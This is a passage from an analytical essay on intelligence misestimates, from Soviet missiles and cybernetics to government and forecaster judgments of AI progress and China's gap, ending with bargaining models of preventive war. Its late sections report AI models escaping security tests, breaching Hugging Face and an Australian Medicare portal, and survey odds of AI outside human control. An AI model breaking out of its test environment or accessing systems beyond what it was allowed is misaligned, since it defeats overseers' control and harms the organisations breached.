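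Soviet secrecy and a shared assumption caused most of the error in American missile estimates, and secret American intelligence collection corrected it. No outsider could have counted the launchers. But the RAND analysts all had clearances and worked from the same wrong numbers, so their agreement did not confirm those numbers. Ellsberg wrote that the new estimate invalidated nearly all the classified studies he had read for years.

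In 1976, the CIA let an outside group known as Team B rework its evidence. Critics were still citing the opposite error at the time, the missile forecasts of the later 1960s that Abbot Smith had conceded were too low.

### Soviet biological weapons

Western governments underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme for longer than they misjudged the bomb or the missiles. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly built the largest programme in history. American officials suspected cheating, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 60 people in 1979. But they did not learn how big the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. He described Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that worked on weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head,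 later said it had employed tens of thousands of people.

Soviet concealment can explain most of this error. A laboratory that grows anthrax for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines, so satellites were far less useful than they had been for missiles. Independent scientists also did worse than the government on the best-known question, the cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths. The Soviets blamed tainted meat, and in the 1980s the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found that explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city, and in 1994 the team showed that the anthrax had escaped into the air from a military site.

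According to *Are you really in a race?*, the Soviet leadership also seriously misjudged its rival, believing that the Americans were ahead and would cheat on the treaty. President Nixon had in fact publicly ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Soviet officials were running a secret programme of their own, so they had little reason to believe a rival's public statement.

### A warning during the Cuban missile crisis

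American estimates of Soviet AI began with cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener defined in 1948 as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. In the Soviet Union the word came to cover AI, computing, factory automation and economic planning. The historian Slava Gerovitch writes in Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) that Soviet propagandists attacked cybernetics as a pseudo-science in the early 1950s, but that reform-minded scientists took it up after Stalin's death. By 1961 the Communist Party was promising to use it throughout the economy. Enthusiasts wanted to link regional computer centres into one automated system that would plan and manage all Soviet production.

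The CIA set up a special branch under John J. Ford to study Soviet cybernetics. On 15 October 1962 Ford gave an informal talk at the home of the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to an audience that included the attorney general, Robert Kennedy. News of the Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Two days later he sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, a historian and special assistant to President Kennedy. Ford wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position on the subject.

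On 20 October, at the height of the crisis, Schlesinger passed the warning to Robert Kennedy. He wrote that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would bring "a tremendous advantage", and that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have "self-teaching computers" controlling whole groups of industries. He concluded that "we are finished" if the Americans went on neglecting the subject. The memo is in Schlesinger's papers at the Kennedy Library.

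The warning went from a CIA official to the president's brother in five days, without any other agency having to agree to it. Hierarchy did not distort this forecast, and a few more layers might have improved it, since economists at other agencies would probably have asked how many computers the Soviets had. The CIA's Saigon station later used a similar shortcut to get accurate forecasts past the ambassador, but avoiding review lets bad forecasts through just as easily.

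The government did correct itself. In November President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to have experts compare American and Soviet work. Wiesner assembled a panel that included the economist Kenneth Arrow, the mathematician John Tukey and the computer scientist Willis Ware. It met several times in 1963 and stopped after Kennedy's death and Wiesner's resignation.

### The 1964 report on Soviet AI

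CIA analysts judged in *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR* (1964) that Soviet research was "about as advanced" as American work and would progress as fast or faster. They thought important theoretical advances were "highly probable" within five years, and that Soviet engineers would probably be able to build the equipment once the theory was ready.

The analysts acknowledged in the preface that AI's potential could be "only dimly seen and not evaluated at present". Some pages after the conclusions, they explained that American AI researchers had split into rival schools and had no agreed standard for judging Soviet work. One school might fault the Soviets for neglecting its favourite method, while another praised them for avoiding a dead end. The analysts called the two countries roughly equal after comparing their work on a few shared problems, such as recognising patterns and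 searching for solutions. An official who read only the numbered conclusions would have learned that the Soviets were level and perhaps gaining, but not that experts disagreed about how to judge Soviet work.

Secrecy cannot be the main reason for the report's mistakes. The report draws chiefly on published Soviet literature. The CIA's catalogue lists it as originally unclassified, and its opening pages carry none of the secrecy stamps found on the agency's 1966 report on cybernetics. But the CIA printed numbered copies for an internal distribution list and released the text only in 2018, so few of the American AI researchers who could easily have checked its claims in 1964 are likely to have seen it.

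The analysts put a lot of weight on official support, arguing that the Soviets were apparently progressing faster because their government gave AI more recognition and money. They had plenty of evidence for the recognition, including Party statements, new research councils and seminars for students, but much less for the money. Researchers who depend on the Party have a reason to describe their work as important to the Party, so the Soviet hierarchy had shaped the literature before any American read it.

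The analysts also treated open debate as a strength. In June 1962 about 1,000 specialists met in Moscow to discuss topics that included whether a machine could think. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov argued that a sufficiently complete model of a thinking being would itself be one, and the physiologist Pyotr Anokhin insisted that machines could solve only the problems people set them. The analysts saw such arguments as rare examples of intellectual freedom, and inferred that the regime must value AI highly to allow them. Freedom to argue probably did help Soviet theory. But people can debate whether machines think without building any, so the conference was weak evidence about what Soviet engineers could build.

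The report excluded ordinary computing, and so left out the main Soviet weakness, a shortage of digital computers. The analysts expected AI to depend more and more on analog hardware, perhaps modelled on the brain, and less on digital computers. If they had been right, a country short of digital computers could still have led in AI. But AI researchers did most of their work on digital computers for decades, so the analysts' mistake about the technology led them to misjudge the Soviet Union.

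The performance figures came from Soviet researchers too. One machine in Kiev reportedly failed to recognise only 2 of 35,000 typed numbers. The analysts noted that CIA could find no published reliability figures for another scheme. They also cited an agency memo from earlier in 1964, *The Meaning of Cybernetics in the USSR*, to explain what the Soviet government wanted from the field. According to Baltic Worlds, that memo contained the false claim that architects were already planning the Moscow headquarters of an automated economic system on a site officials had chosen.

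The United States Intelligence Board's *Scientific and Technical Intelligence* (1962) estimated that the Soviet bloc's openly available literature came to 3.5 million pages, about half of them with some scientific or technical value. American agencies translated 300,000 pages a year, so at best they translated about one useful page in six. The board's members, who headed the intelligence agencies, also heard frequent complaints that compartments were impeding analysis. They warned against judging Soviet progress by American experience, which the CIA had done when it estimated progress on the Soviet bomb.

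The report's forecast about theory was more accurate than its reputation suggests, because important work did appear within five years. In the same year as the report, Mark Ayzerman, Emmanuel Braverman and Lev Rozonoer published a pattern recognition method that became a foundation of the support vector machine, a leading AI technique of the 1990s. The analysts had singled out Ayzerman and Braverman as important. In 1968, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, from the same Moscow institute, published a basic result on when a machine that learns from examples will also succeed on new ones. The report's forecast about turning theory into equipment was wrong.

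### The Secret report of 1966

Two years later, CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) covered the whole Soviet-bloc effort. It was classified Secret, although its analysts also relied heavily on published work. They judged that Soviet progress was "accelerating". In one year the number of cybernetics institutes had roughly doubled, and at least four new journals had appeared. The analysts had also noticed more than 100 computer centres for the first time, and thought some of these might join several thousand others in a "Unified Information Network" that would collect and process information for the whole country.

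These numbers mostly describe effort. Some of the new institutes were existing computer centres under a new name, as the analysts recorded for Yerevan and Baku. A centre "observed for the first time" in 1965 may have existed earlier, and the analysts did not report how many computers it had.

But the 1966 report is more careful than the alarm of 1962. It described the Soviets as "still at an early stage" in building the network. It praised a new Soviet computer, the BESM-6, but forecast that machines based on it would not be widely available for some years. It also cited an American review of one narrow field, the logical design of circuits, which found the Soviets behind overall but ahead on certain problems. That finding is more useful than a general claim of parity because specialists could check it problem by problem.

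Only a year earlier, CIA analysts had written that regional computer centres would be connected to each other by 1967, according to Baltic Worlds. The agency's estimates were therefore becoming more accurate, but slowly, and the growing list of institutes still gave readers the impression that the Soviet Union was speeding ahead. If anything, the Secret label made correction harder, because it kept the report from most of the American computer scientists who could have explained that a list of institutes is weak evidence of progress in computing.

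### What became of the Soviet programme

The national network was never built. In 1967, when the regional centres were supposed to be linked, the Moscow institute in charge of the economic plan received its first computer, a slow machine that it had to install in a local school. The institute's own building was not finished until the mid-1970s, and its first network joined only two computers. Lithuania had nine computers in 1968. The Ministry of Defence was building its own network but refused to share it.

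The mathematician Viktor Glushkov promoted the most ambitious plan, known as OGAS. CIA analysts had described him in 1964 as one of the most politically powerful men in the field. The project began in 1962 and was refused funding in 1970, according to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*. Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, blames its failure on competition between self-interested institutions. Officials also had reason to fear a system that would make many of their decisions for them. The CIA had mistaken scientists' enthusiasm for government policy, when much of the Soviet bureaucracy was quietly working against the scientists.

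Soviet secrecy contributed to that mistake, because budget fights between ministries did not appear in the journals. Still, the agency had some hints. In the 1960s one of its contacts talked to a Soviet professor named Kerimov, who knew that cybernetics had become something of a fad, according to Vice's *CIA Document Claims Soviet Union Was Developing Cybernetic Telepathy*. When the contact asked for concrete results, Kerimov was not ready to give an example, according to IFLScience's *Soviet Cyber Telepathy Research Revealed by Declassified 1960s CIA Reports*. One professor's evasive answer proves little, but asking for results was a better way to judge the research than counting new institutes.

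At the end of the 1960s the Soviet government chose to base its next family of computers on IBM's designs. By the 1980s American analysts usually described Soviet computing as years behind, and they worried mainly about how much Western technology the Soviets were copying or stealing.

Several of the president's advisers had seen the weakness much earlier. In November 1962 Arrow wrote that Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than what American companies were already doing, and that the Soviets were collecting huge amounts of economic data but nobody had worked out how to use it. Wiesner thought the "cybernetics gap" was ridiculous. He visited the Soviet Union in 1964 to see the results, and the only modern automated plant he could find was one that bottled champagne.

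Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, also worked with the panel. He later recalled that it had dismissed the CIA's document as "a fairy story". He pointed out that he and his colleagues had a financial reason to endorse the document, because a frightened government would have paid generously for American AI research, but they still reported that the threat was not real. The Defense Department began to fund the field heavily in 1963 anyway.

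The White House had shown these critics the CIA's claims, so they were not complete outsiders. They knew how computers and economies worked, and they had no obligations to the branch that had raised the alarm. People without any access were divided. An American reviewing a Soviet book on cybernetics warned in a research journal that cybernetics might be one of the weapons with which Khrushchev hoped to "bury" the West. Wiesner's panel gives some support to the idea that a closed establishment does better when it lets independent experts see its evidence.

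Simon judged the Soviets better than he forecast AI. In 1965 he wrongly predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do.

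## How governments have judged AI progress since 2017

Simon overestimated AI progress in 1965, and the Pentagon's scientific advisers underestimated it half a century later, months before the design behind today's language models appeared. Governments have since published plans, commission reports and threat assessments that contain predictions about AI, although officials rarely call them forecasts. Some of these predictions are specific enough to check against events. Intelligence agencies also give policymakers classified assessments, which may be more precise than the public ones or may contradict them, so a vague public sentence is weak evidence of what officials privately believe.

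### The Pentagon's advisers in 2017

In 2016 the Pentagon's research office asked JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, whether recent advances in AI were leading towards AGI. In its request, the office gave its own view that the department "must develop the science base for general machine intelligence".

In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the JASON scientists defined AGI as machines that could do any task a human might do, and they saw no sign of rapid progress towards it. They thought deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, might affect AGI "only modestly", and they advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI research modest.

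Five months later, researchers at Google published the transformer, the deep-learning design that underlies today's language models. One such model can write software, prove theorems and summarise a legal file. JASON gave no date or probability for AGI, so nobody can score its forecast. But its funding advice in effect assumed that deep learning would not lead to general abilities, and that assumption was wrong.

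JASON's record on narrower questions was mixed. The scientists correctly expected that only organisations with huge datasets and many chips would be able to do leading research. They also warned that engineers had no mature way to verify how neural networks would behave, which is still a problem. Their emphasis on the need for large sets of labelled examples has held up less well, because language models learn mostly from unlabelled text.

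The executive summary and a later chapter gave different forecasts for self-driving cars. According to the summary, policy limited these vehicles more than technology did. The later chapter predicted at least a decade of hard work before the military could use autonomous ground vehicles, and considered driver assistance more likely than full autonomy. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 but needed years of engineering to reach other cities, so the later chapter was more accurate. An official who read only the summary got the worse forecast, much as readers of the CIA's numbered conclusions had in 1964.

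A shared assumption explains JASON's mistake about AGI better than secrecy or rank does. All its briefings were unclassified, and the scientists contradicted the office that was paying them, which Prendergast's yes-men would not have done. JASON wrote that most computer scientists thought the supposed existential threats from AI were "at best uninformed", and its briefers came largely from universities. Yet JASON had also concluded that the leading research was moving to large organisations with more data and chips.

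### China's targets and the American reading of them

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, was more specific. Its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of July 2017 set goals for three dates.

| Year | Goal for the technology | Goal for the core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the world's advanced countries overall | Over 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan |
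| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan |

Officials can work to meet a target, but they can also make it seem that they have met it. Chinese authorities estimated the size of their AI industry at more than 700 billion yuan in 2024, well above the goal for 2025, but they also decide what counts as AI. It is doubtful that China met its 2020 goal for the technology itself. OpenAI published GPT-3, the most capable language model of its day, in June 2020, and no Chinese developer had anything comparable until the following year.

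American intelligence supports the view that China has met its 2025 goal. The annual threat assessment from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) described Chinese firms as already world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance. Although American agencies have no reason to flatter China, they may have reasons to exaggerate its strength.

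In the 1960s, CIA analysts took Soviet enthusiasm for cybernetics too seriously. Anyone who applied that lesson to China's AI plan would have underestimated China. Unlike Soviet cyberneticists, Chinese companies were selling products that outsiders could buy and test.

American officials then adopted Beijing's target date of 2030. In its 2021 *Final Report*, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress and chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, called China a peer in many areas of AI. It also took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. In 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) judged that China "almost certainly" had a strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, and a year later it again gave 2030 as the date by which China aims to lead.

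The agencies were nearly certain that Beijing had an ambition it had published eight years earlier. They did not estimate the chance that China would succeed, so their judgment will be correct whether or not China leads in 2030.

The commission also urged the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, which assumed that the government could move that fast. It fell short on one small measure. By February 2026 the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to a Government Accountability Office audit reported by Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

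### What the yearly threat assessments commit to

US intelligence agencies have steadily given AI more space in their threat reports. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares three editions. In 2024 the agencies wrote that AI was "moving into its industrial age" and might help rivals develop new chemical weapons. In 2025 they focused on Russia's use of AI against drones and on China's strategy. The 2026 edition calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and has a section on it.

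The 2026 section gives no date by which AI systems will reach any capability and no estimate of how far China trails. The agencies are more precise elsewhere in the same document. ODNI projects that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and judges that Iran could develop a usable long-range missile by then.

In 2025 the agencies also judged that China would struggle to make advanced 7-nanometre chips in high volume and at high quality unless it obtained a type of machine that Western governments withhold from it. The agencies have long experience tracking factories and machines, but much less experience forecasting what software will be able to do.

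Governments have sometimes presented old developments as new. In 2026 they described the use of AI to influence targeting in recent conflicts as a significant shift in warfare, but the Congressional Research Service had already reported in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) that algorithms were helping American forces identify targets in Iraq and Syria.

The cyber section of the 2026 assessment does not mention AI, although Gabbard told senators at the hearing on the assessment that criminals had used an AI tool to extort governments and hospitals. An article in The National Interest (2026) accused the agencies of hedging on current cyber operations and of underestimating America's adversaries generally. The article favored a firmer line against those adversaries, so its criticism is not neutral, but the assessment does hedge.

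The clearest change concerns disinformation. In 2024 the Director, the head of the CIA and a senior State Department official all warned senators about propaganda made with AI. Defense One found no meaningful mention of the subject in the 2026 assessment or at the hearing. In between, the Trump administration shut down government work against disinformation, while European officials still described the threat as growing. Rank appears to have affected the judgment, since the leaders had changed without any obvious change in the evidence. Limited space may also have forced the agencies to choose among many subjects.

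### A committee to forecast AGI

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the yearly defence act, orders the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must analyse how AI that could enable AGI is likely to develop over several time horizons, and whether adversaries are pursuing it. It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The Pentagon must then publish the unclassified part of the report.

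By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the committee had met or written anything. That is weak evidence of inactivity, since the law does not require the committee to publish anything before its report, and the members may be working in secret.

The committee's membership gives more reason for doubt. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and most of the other named members are under secretaries or the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The law reserves no seat for an independent AI researcher or a professional forecaster. Several members run organisations whose budgets could depend on the committee's conclusions.

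The law doesn't require probabilities either, and it doesn't define AGI. When DefenseScoop (2025) explained the committee, it had to use IBM's definition, under which AGI matches or exceeds people's cognitive abilities on any task. No one could score a forecast that "AGI is unlikely before 2035" unless the committee chose its own definition.

Lawmakers have been more willing than the intelligence agencies to use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The original Senate bill, introduced by Mike Rounds, would have named the group the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee (U.S. Congress, 2025). The final act removed AGI from the group's name but kept it in its duties. In June 2026, an amendment before the House proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the Pentagon's AI office (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

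### What practitioners say when nobody can name them

The public texts are cautious, but many people who have worked in the same establishments are not. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that kept all answers confidential. About 87 percent of the respondents were current or former government employees, with a median of ten years' service.

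The survey defined "AGI-like" systems as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Respondents gave the year by which they thought such systems were as likely as not to exist. The median was 2032, with 63 percent choosing 2032 or earlier and 80 percent choosing 2035 or earlier. For AI that greatly surpasses people in every domain, the median was 2038, although twenty respondents said it would never arrive.

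They also estimated the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 percent, but the middle half ranged from 15 to 75 percent. The wide spread suggests that people understood the question differently. Some may have pictured one runaway program and others a permanent loss of human authority. Only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050, so many evidently did not expect losing control to be a disaster on that scale.

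One explanation for the contrast with official texts is that the analysts' superiors removed the bolder judgments. The survey gives this some support. Respondents ranked disinformation second among the threats from AI, and 51 percent placed it in their top three, but the agencies' public assessment barely mentioned it. Of those who answered the cybersecurity questions, 90 percent rated AI's help in finding and exploiting software flaws a high or critical risk, but the official cyber section did not mention AI.

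But when asked about the greatest gap in their community's understanding of AI, respondents most often said that colleagues underestimated how fast it was advancing. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. If most officials at every level doubt that AGI is near, a cautious assessment accurately reflects their opinion and doesn't imply that anyone censored it.

The scope of the agencies' yearly assessment also explains part of their caution. It covers mainly foreign dangers in the coming year, and an American company may well be the first to build AGI. But scope can't explain all of the caution, because the same document contains a missile forecast for 2035.

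Who was surveyed matters at least as much. The institute invited people through its professional networks, asked them to suggest others and paid $150 for a completed survey. The project's funder and partner, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Of 350 people invited, 111 answered, and 93 percent of those had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Sixty-three percent expected AGI-like systems by 2032. If that was about 70 people, and only a third of the 239 who didn't answer agreed with them, the share among everyone invited would be about 43 percent.

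Roughly 20 respondents, about a fifth of those with government experience, had served in an intelligence agency, so few are likely to have written threat assessments. The survey is good evidence that many informed officials expect AGI soon, but it cannot show what the agencies' analysts wrote before their superiors edited the drafts.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that the practitioners' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, citing the AI Futures Project's model and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The Metaculus question concerns "weakly general" AI, a lower bar than the survey's, so the match is looser than it looks. Agreement also doesn't show that either group is right, because both read the same news about the same models. The officials in Friedman's surveys were badly overconfident in their quick judgments, which is a reason to treat the 33 percent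 figure with care.

### Outside forecasters and the mathematics olympiad

Professional forecasters have a poor record on AI too. In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists estimated long-term risks to humanity and answered shorter-term questions about AI. In 2025, the institute published a comparison of the forecasts with what had happened.

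The most striking miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that level in July 2025. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the superforecasters scored about 0.95 and the specialists about 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by guessing 50 percent.

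Three other questions asked how well AI would do by mid-2025 on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists gave them 24.6 percent. The superforecasters' skill at predicting elections and wars did not carry over to AI, and the specialists, though more accurate, also did badly.

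OpenAI had some of the missing evidence. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was running, and released it the following March. The model scored 86 percent on the general-knowledge test. A forecaster who had seen it in August would have expected much faster progress than one who had seen only the public models.

Later panels have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In a 2025 study by the same institute, experts in biology and biosecurity forecast when AI would match a strong team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and most expected this after 2030. When the institute and its partners ran the test, they found that an OpenAI model released that April already matched such a team. Katja Grace and colleagues survey thousands of published AI researchers, who in 2022 gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by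 2060. A year later, that date had moved up to 2047.

Such a large revision suggests that forecasters may now overcorrect for having been too slow. In November 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027, because AI was already speeding up its own research.

These results suggest that secrecy and hierarchy don't explain the whole official record, because forecasters with no clearances and no superiors also underestimated AI, as JASON did. The outsiders' failures are visible only because they published probabilities. No closed establishment has done so for the same questions, so nobody can say which group did better.

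### Surprises, and who knew first

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, and let anyone download it. It did about as well as a similar model OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought.

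Little of the relevant information was secret. DeepSeek had previewed its reasoning system in November and published a detailed paper in December on the cheap training of an earlier model. The news still surprised investors, who had a strong financial reason to follow such publications. Schmidt, who had chaired the national commission, put the American lead at two or three years in May 2024, but in November he said China had caught up remarkably in six months. He corrected his estimate before the release of R1, which shows that an attentive outsider could see the change coming.

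Two months after R1's release, ODNI described a Chinese "boom in generative AI" and the rapid appearance of many models, without naming DeepSeek in that passage. The description was accurate but came after the event. It is not publicly known whether a classified assessment had warned of it earlier. An analyst could have given that warning from published papers alone, and a preference for secret sources would have made those papers easier to miss.

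The next surprise came from inside the companies. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a security test and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 30 July Anthropic reported three real-world incidents during tests of its models' hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published its own incident report on 4 August. Two days later WIRED reported that a Chinese model, Kimi K3, had also escaped its test environment.

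Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who list these cases, write that safety researchers already knew such behaviour was possible in theory. Governments did not know that it was happening. A committee in the US House of Representatives had to ask OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. The disclosures varied a good deal in detail and rigour, so they are hard to compare. The British government was better placed in one respect, because its institute runs tests and so had an incident of its own to study.

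The practitioner survey closed six days before the first of the disclosures. When its respondents estimated the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, they did not know that several models had recently exceeded their limits.

In a third surprise, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

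During those months, an Australian official counting the known breaches of government systems by AI agents would have missed this one. Any forecast based on that count would have been too low, even if the official was careful and independent of superiors. The information was in a foreign company, not in a compartment or on its way up a chain of command, and the agencies' usual collection methods are poorly designed to watch such companies.

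American officials have responded by seeking more information from the companies. A bipartisan Senate bill would have the Pentagon write new reporting requirements for its large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). In late September the White House announced an executive order and an accord with leading developers (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The resulting task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, first met in October. It commissioned a report on AI risk and told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, to set up ways of reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

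These steps could improve official forecasts and make public ones worse. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described safety measures that the government and the companies were developing in secret. If incident reports reach only cleared officials, independent researchers still won't be able to check the officials' conclusions.

### How far behind is China?

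Politicians most often ask how far China trails the United States in AI, and officials have said that the gap is narrowing but not how large it is. ODNI describes the United States as the leader and China as its most capable competitor. The Pentagon told Congress in December 2025 that Chinese frontier models were narrowing the performance gap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compare this with the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, which puts the gap at about 3 points, down from 17 in 2023.

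In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that the best American model was ahead on almost all of them, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. The centre could describe its methods openly because it is a civilian body that tests models anyone can obtain.

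Independent researchers have gone further and estimated the gap in months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to compare models as of 3 December 2026. It put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, about three months behind the best publicly available models whose weights had not been released. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In November it found that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

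| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI, March 2026 | China's general position | Most capable competitor, no figure |
| Pentagon, December 2025 | Performance of frontier models | Gap narrowing, no figure |
| Stanford's AI Index, 2026 | Performance of leading models | About 3 points, from 17 in 2023 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best downloadable model, which is Chinese, against the best public closed ones | About 3 months |
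| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Downloadable models in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Computing capacity of two large data centres | About 7 percent of the largest |

These figures can all be right because they measure different things. A country can nearly match its rivals on today's benchmarks with much less computing power, for example by learning from their published work, then fall behind when the next generation of models needs far more. The comparisons based on downloadable models also leave out any stronger systems that Chinese companies keep private.

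The more important missing evidence is about unreleased American models. Raschka's estimate of a three-month gap compares only public models. If American companies hold their best systems back for three to nine months, as an AI Futures Project author guesses, and Chinese companies release theirs at once, the gap between the best systems is six to twelve months. If Chinese companies wait just as long, it is still about three. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, and American officials can tell only if American companies share what they have and spies find out what Chinese companies have.

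Secret collection could therefore improve the estimate a good deal, and the agencies may have a better figure than any in the table. But the open estimates come with dates and methods, so someone who doubts them can redo the calculation when the next model appears. ODNI's assessment used evidence only up to 14 March 2026, and by December several companies had replaced their best models. The difference between three months and a year could matter a great deal to a leader deciding in a crisis whether a rival is about to pull ahead.

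## How misjudged AI progress affects the risk of war

A leader who believes that a rival is about to pull ahead in AI may decide to attack first. To judge whether an attack makes sense, she has to forecast how much the rival will gain, how soon, and what losses the attack would bring. A closed security establishment that gets these forecasts wrong could help start a war, although some mistakes might prevent one. No country has yet gone to war over AI, so the evidence comes from theory, older arms races and role-playing exercises.

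### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful settlement should usually leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) found two convincing reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. Leaders may have private information about their strength or determination and a reason to misstate it. Or a state may be growing stronger and have no credible way to promise that it won't use its new strength to demand more.

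Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 points by fighting a war over it. If each thinks it has a 65 percent chance of winning, each expects 55 points from fighting and will refuse a smaller share. Their demands add up to 110, so no division can satisfy both. If both put the odds at 50–50, each would expect only 40 points from war, and both would prefer any split that gave each more than 40. Comparing their forces may not settle their disagreement about the odds, because a country that is weaker than it looks loses bargaining power by admitting it, and one that says it is strong may be bluffing.

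Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect AI to worsen disagreements between rival states about their relative strength. Inspectors can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities, and tests of those capabilities are imprecise. Leaders may also overrate their own strength because an undetected cyberattack has disabled their systems before a confrontation begins. A government that fears sabotage wants to hide how far its AI has advanced, while one that wants concessions may exaggerate its strength, as Khrushchev did during the missile gap.

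### When waiting looks worse than attacking

War can break out because a rising state cannot credibly promise restraint, even when both sides agree about who is stronger. A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon argues that such a state mainly fears the settlement it will have to accept once its rival has grown, rather than a later attack. German leaders risked a general war in 1914 partly because Russia's army was growing. Even if Russia had promised not to push harder in the Balkans, nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger.

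In its simplest form, the rule is that attacking pays when the share of the stake a state expects to lose by waiting is greater than the cost of war. Let p₁ be the rival's chance of winning a war now, p₂ its chance later, and c the cost of war to the declining state as a share of the stake. Fighting now is worth 1 − p₁ − c to that state. Waiting is worth 1 − p₂, if the two sides later divide the stake according to their strength. It therefore does better to attack when:

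p₂ − p₁ > c

Fearon's own model is more realistic because it lets the rising state concede everything until the shift happens, then demand as much as it can without provoking a war. The condition becomes δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where δ is the weight a state gives to next year compared with this one, and c is now measured in years' worth of the stake. With δ at 0.9 and even odds today, a five-point shift never justifies a war, because the rising state can make up for it with a year of generous concessions. But a ten-point shift justifies a war that costs up to four years' worth of the stake. The simple rule therefore overstates the danger of small shifts and understates the danger of large ones.

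AI adds uncertainty about whether the shift will happen. A country might now expect 50 of the 100 points, but only 10 if its rival makes a breakthrough. It would lose 25 points by going to war. If the breakthrough has probability q, the country expects to lose 40q points by waiting, so by the simple rule attacking is better than waiting only when q is above 62.5 percent.

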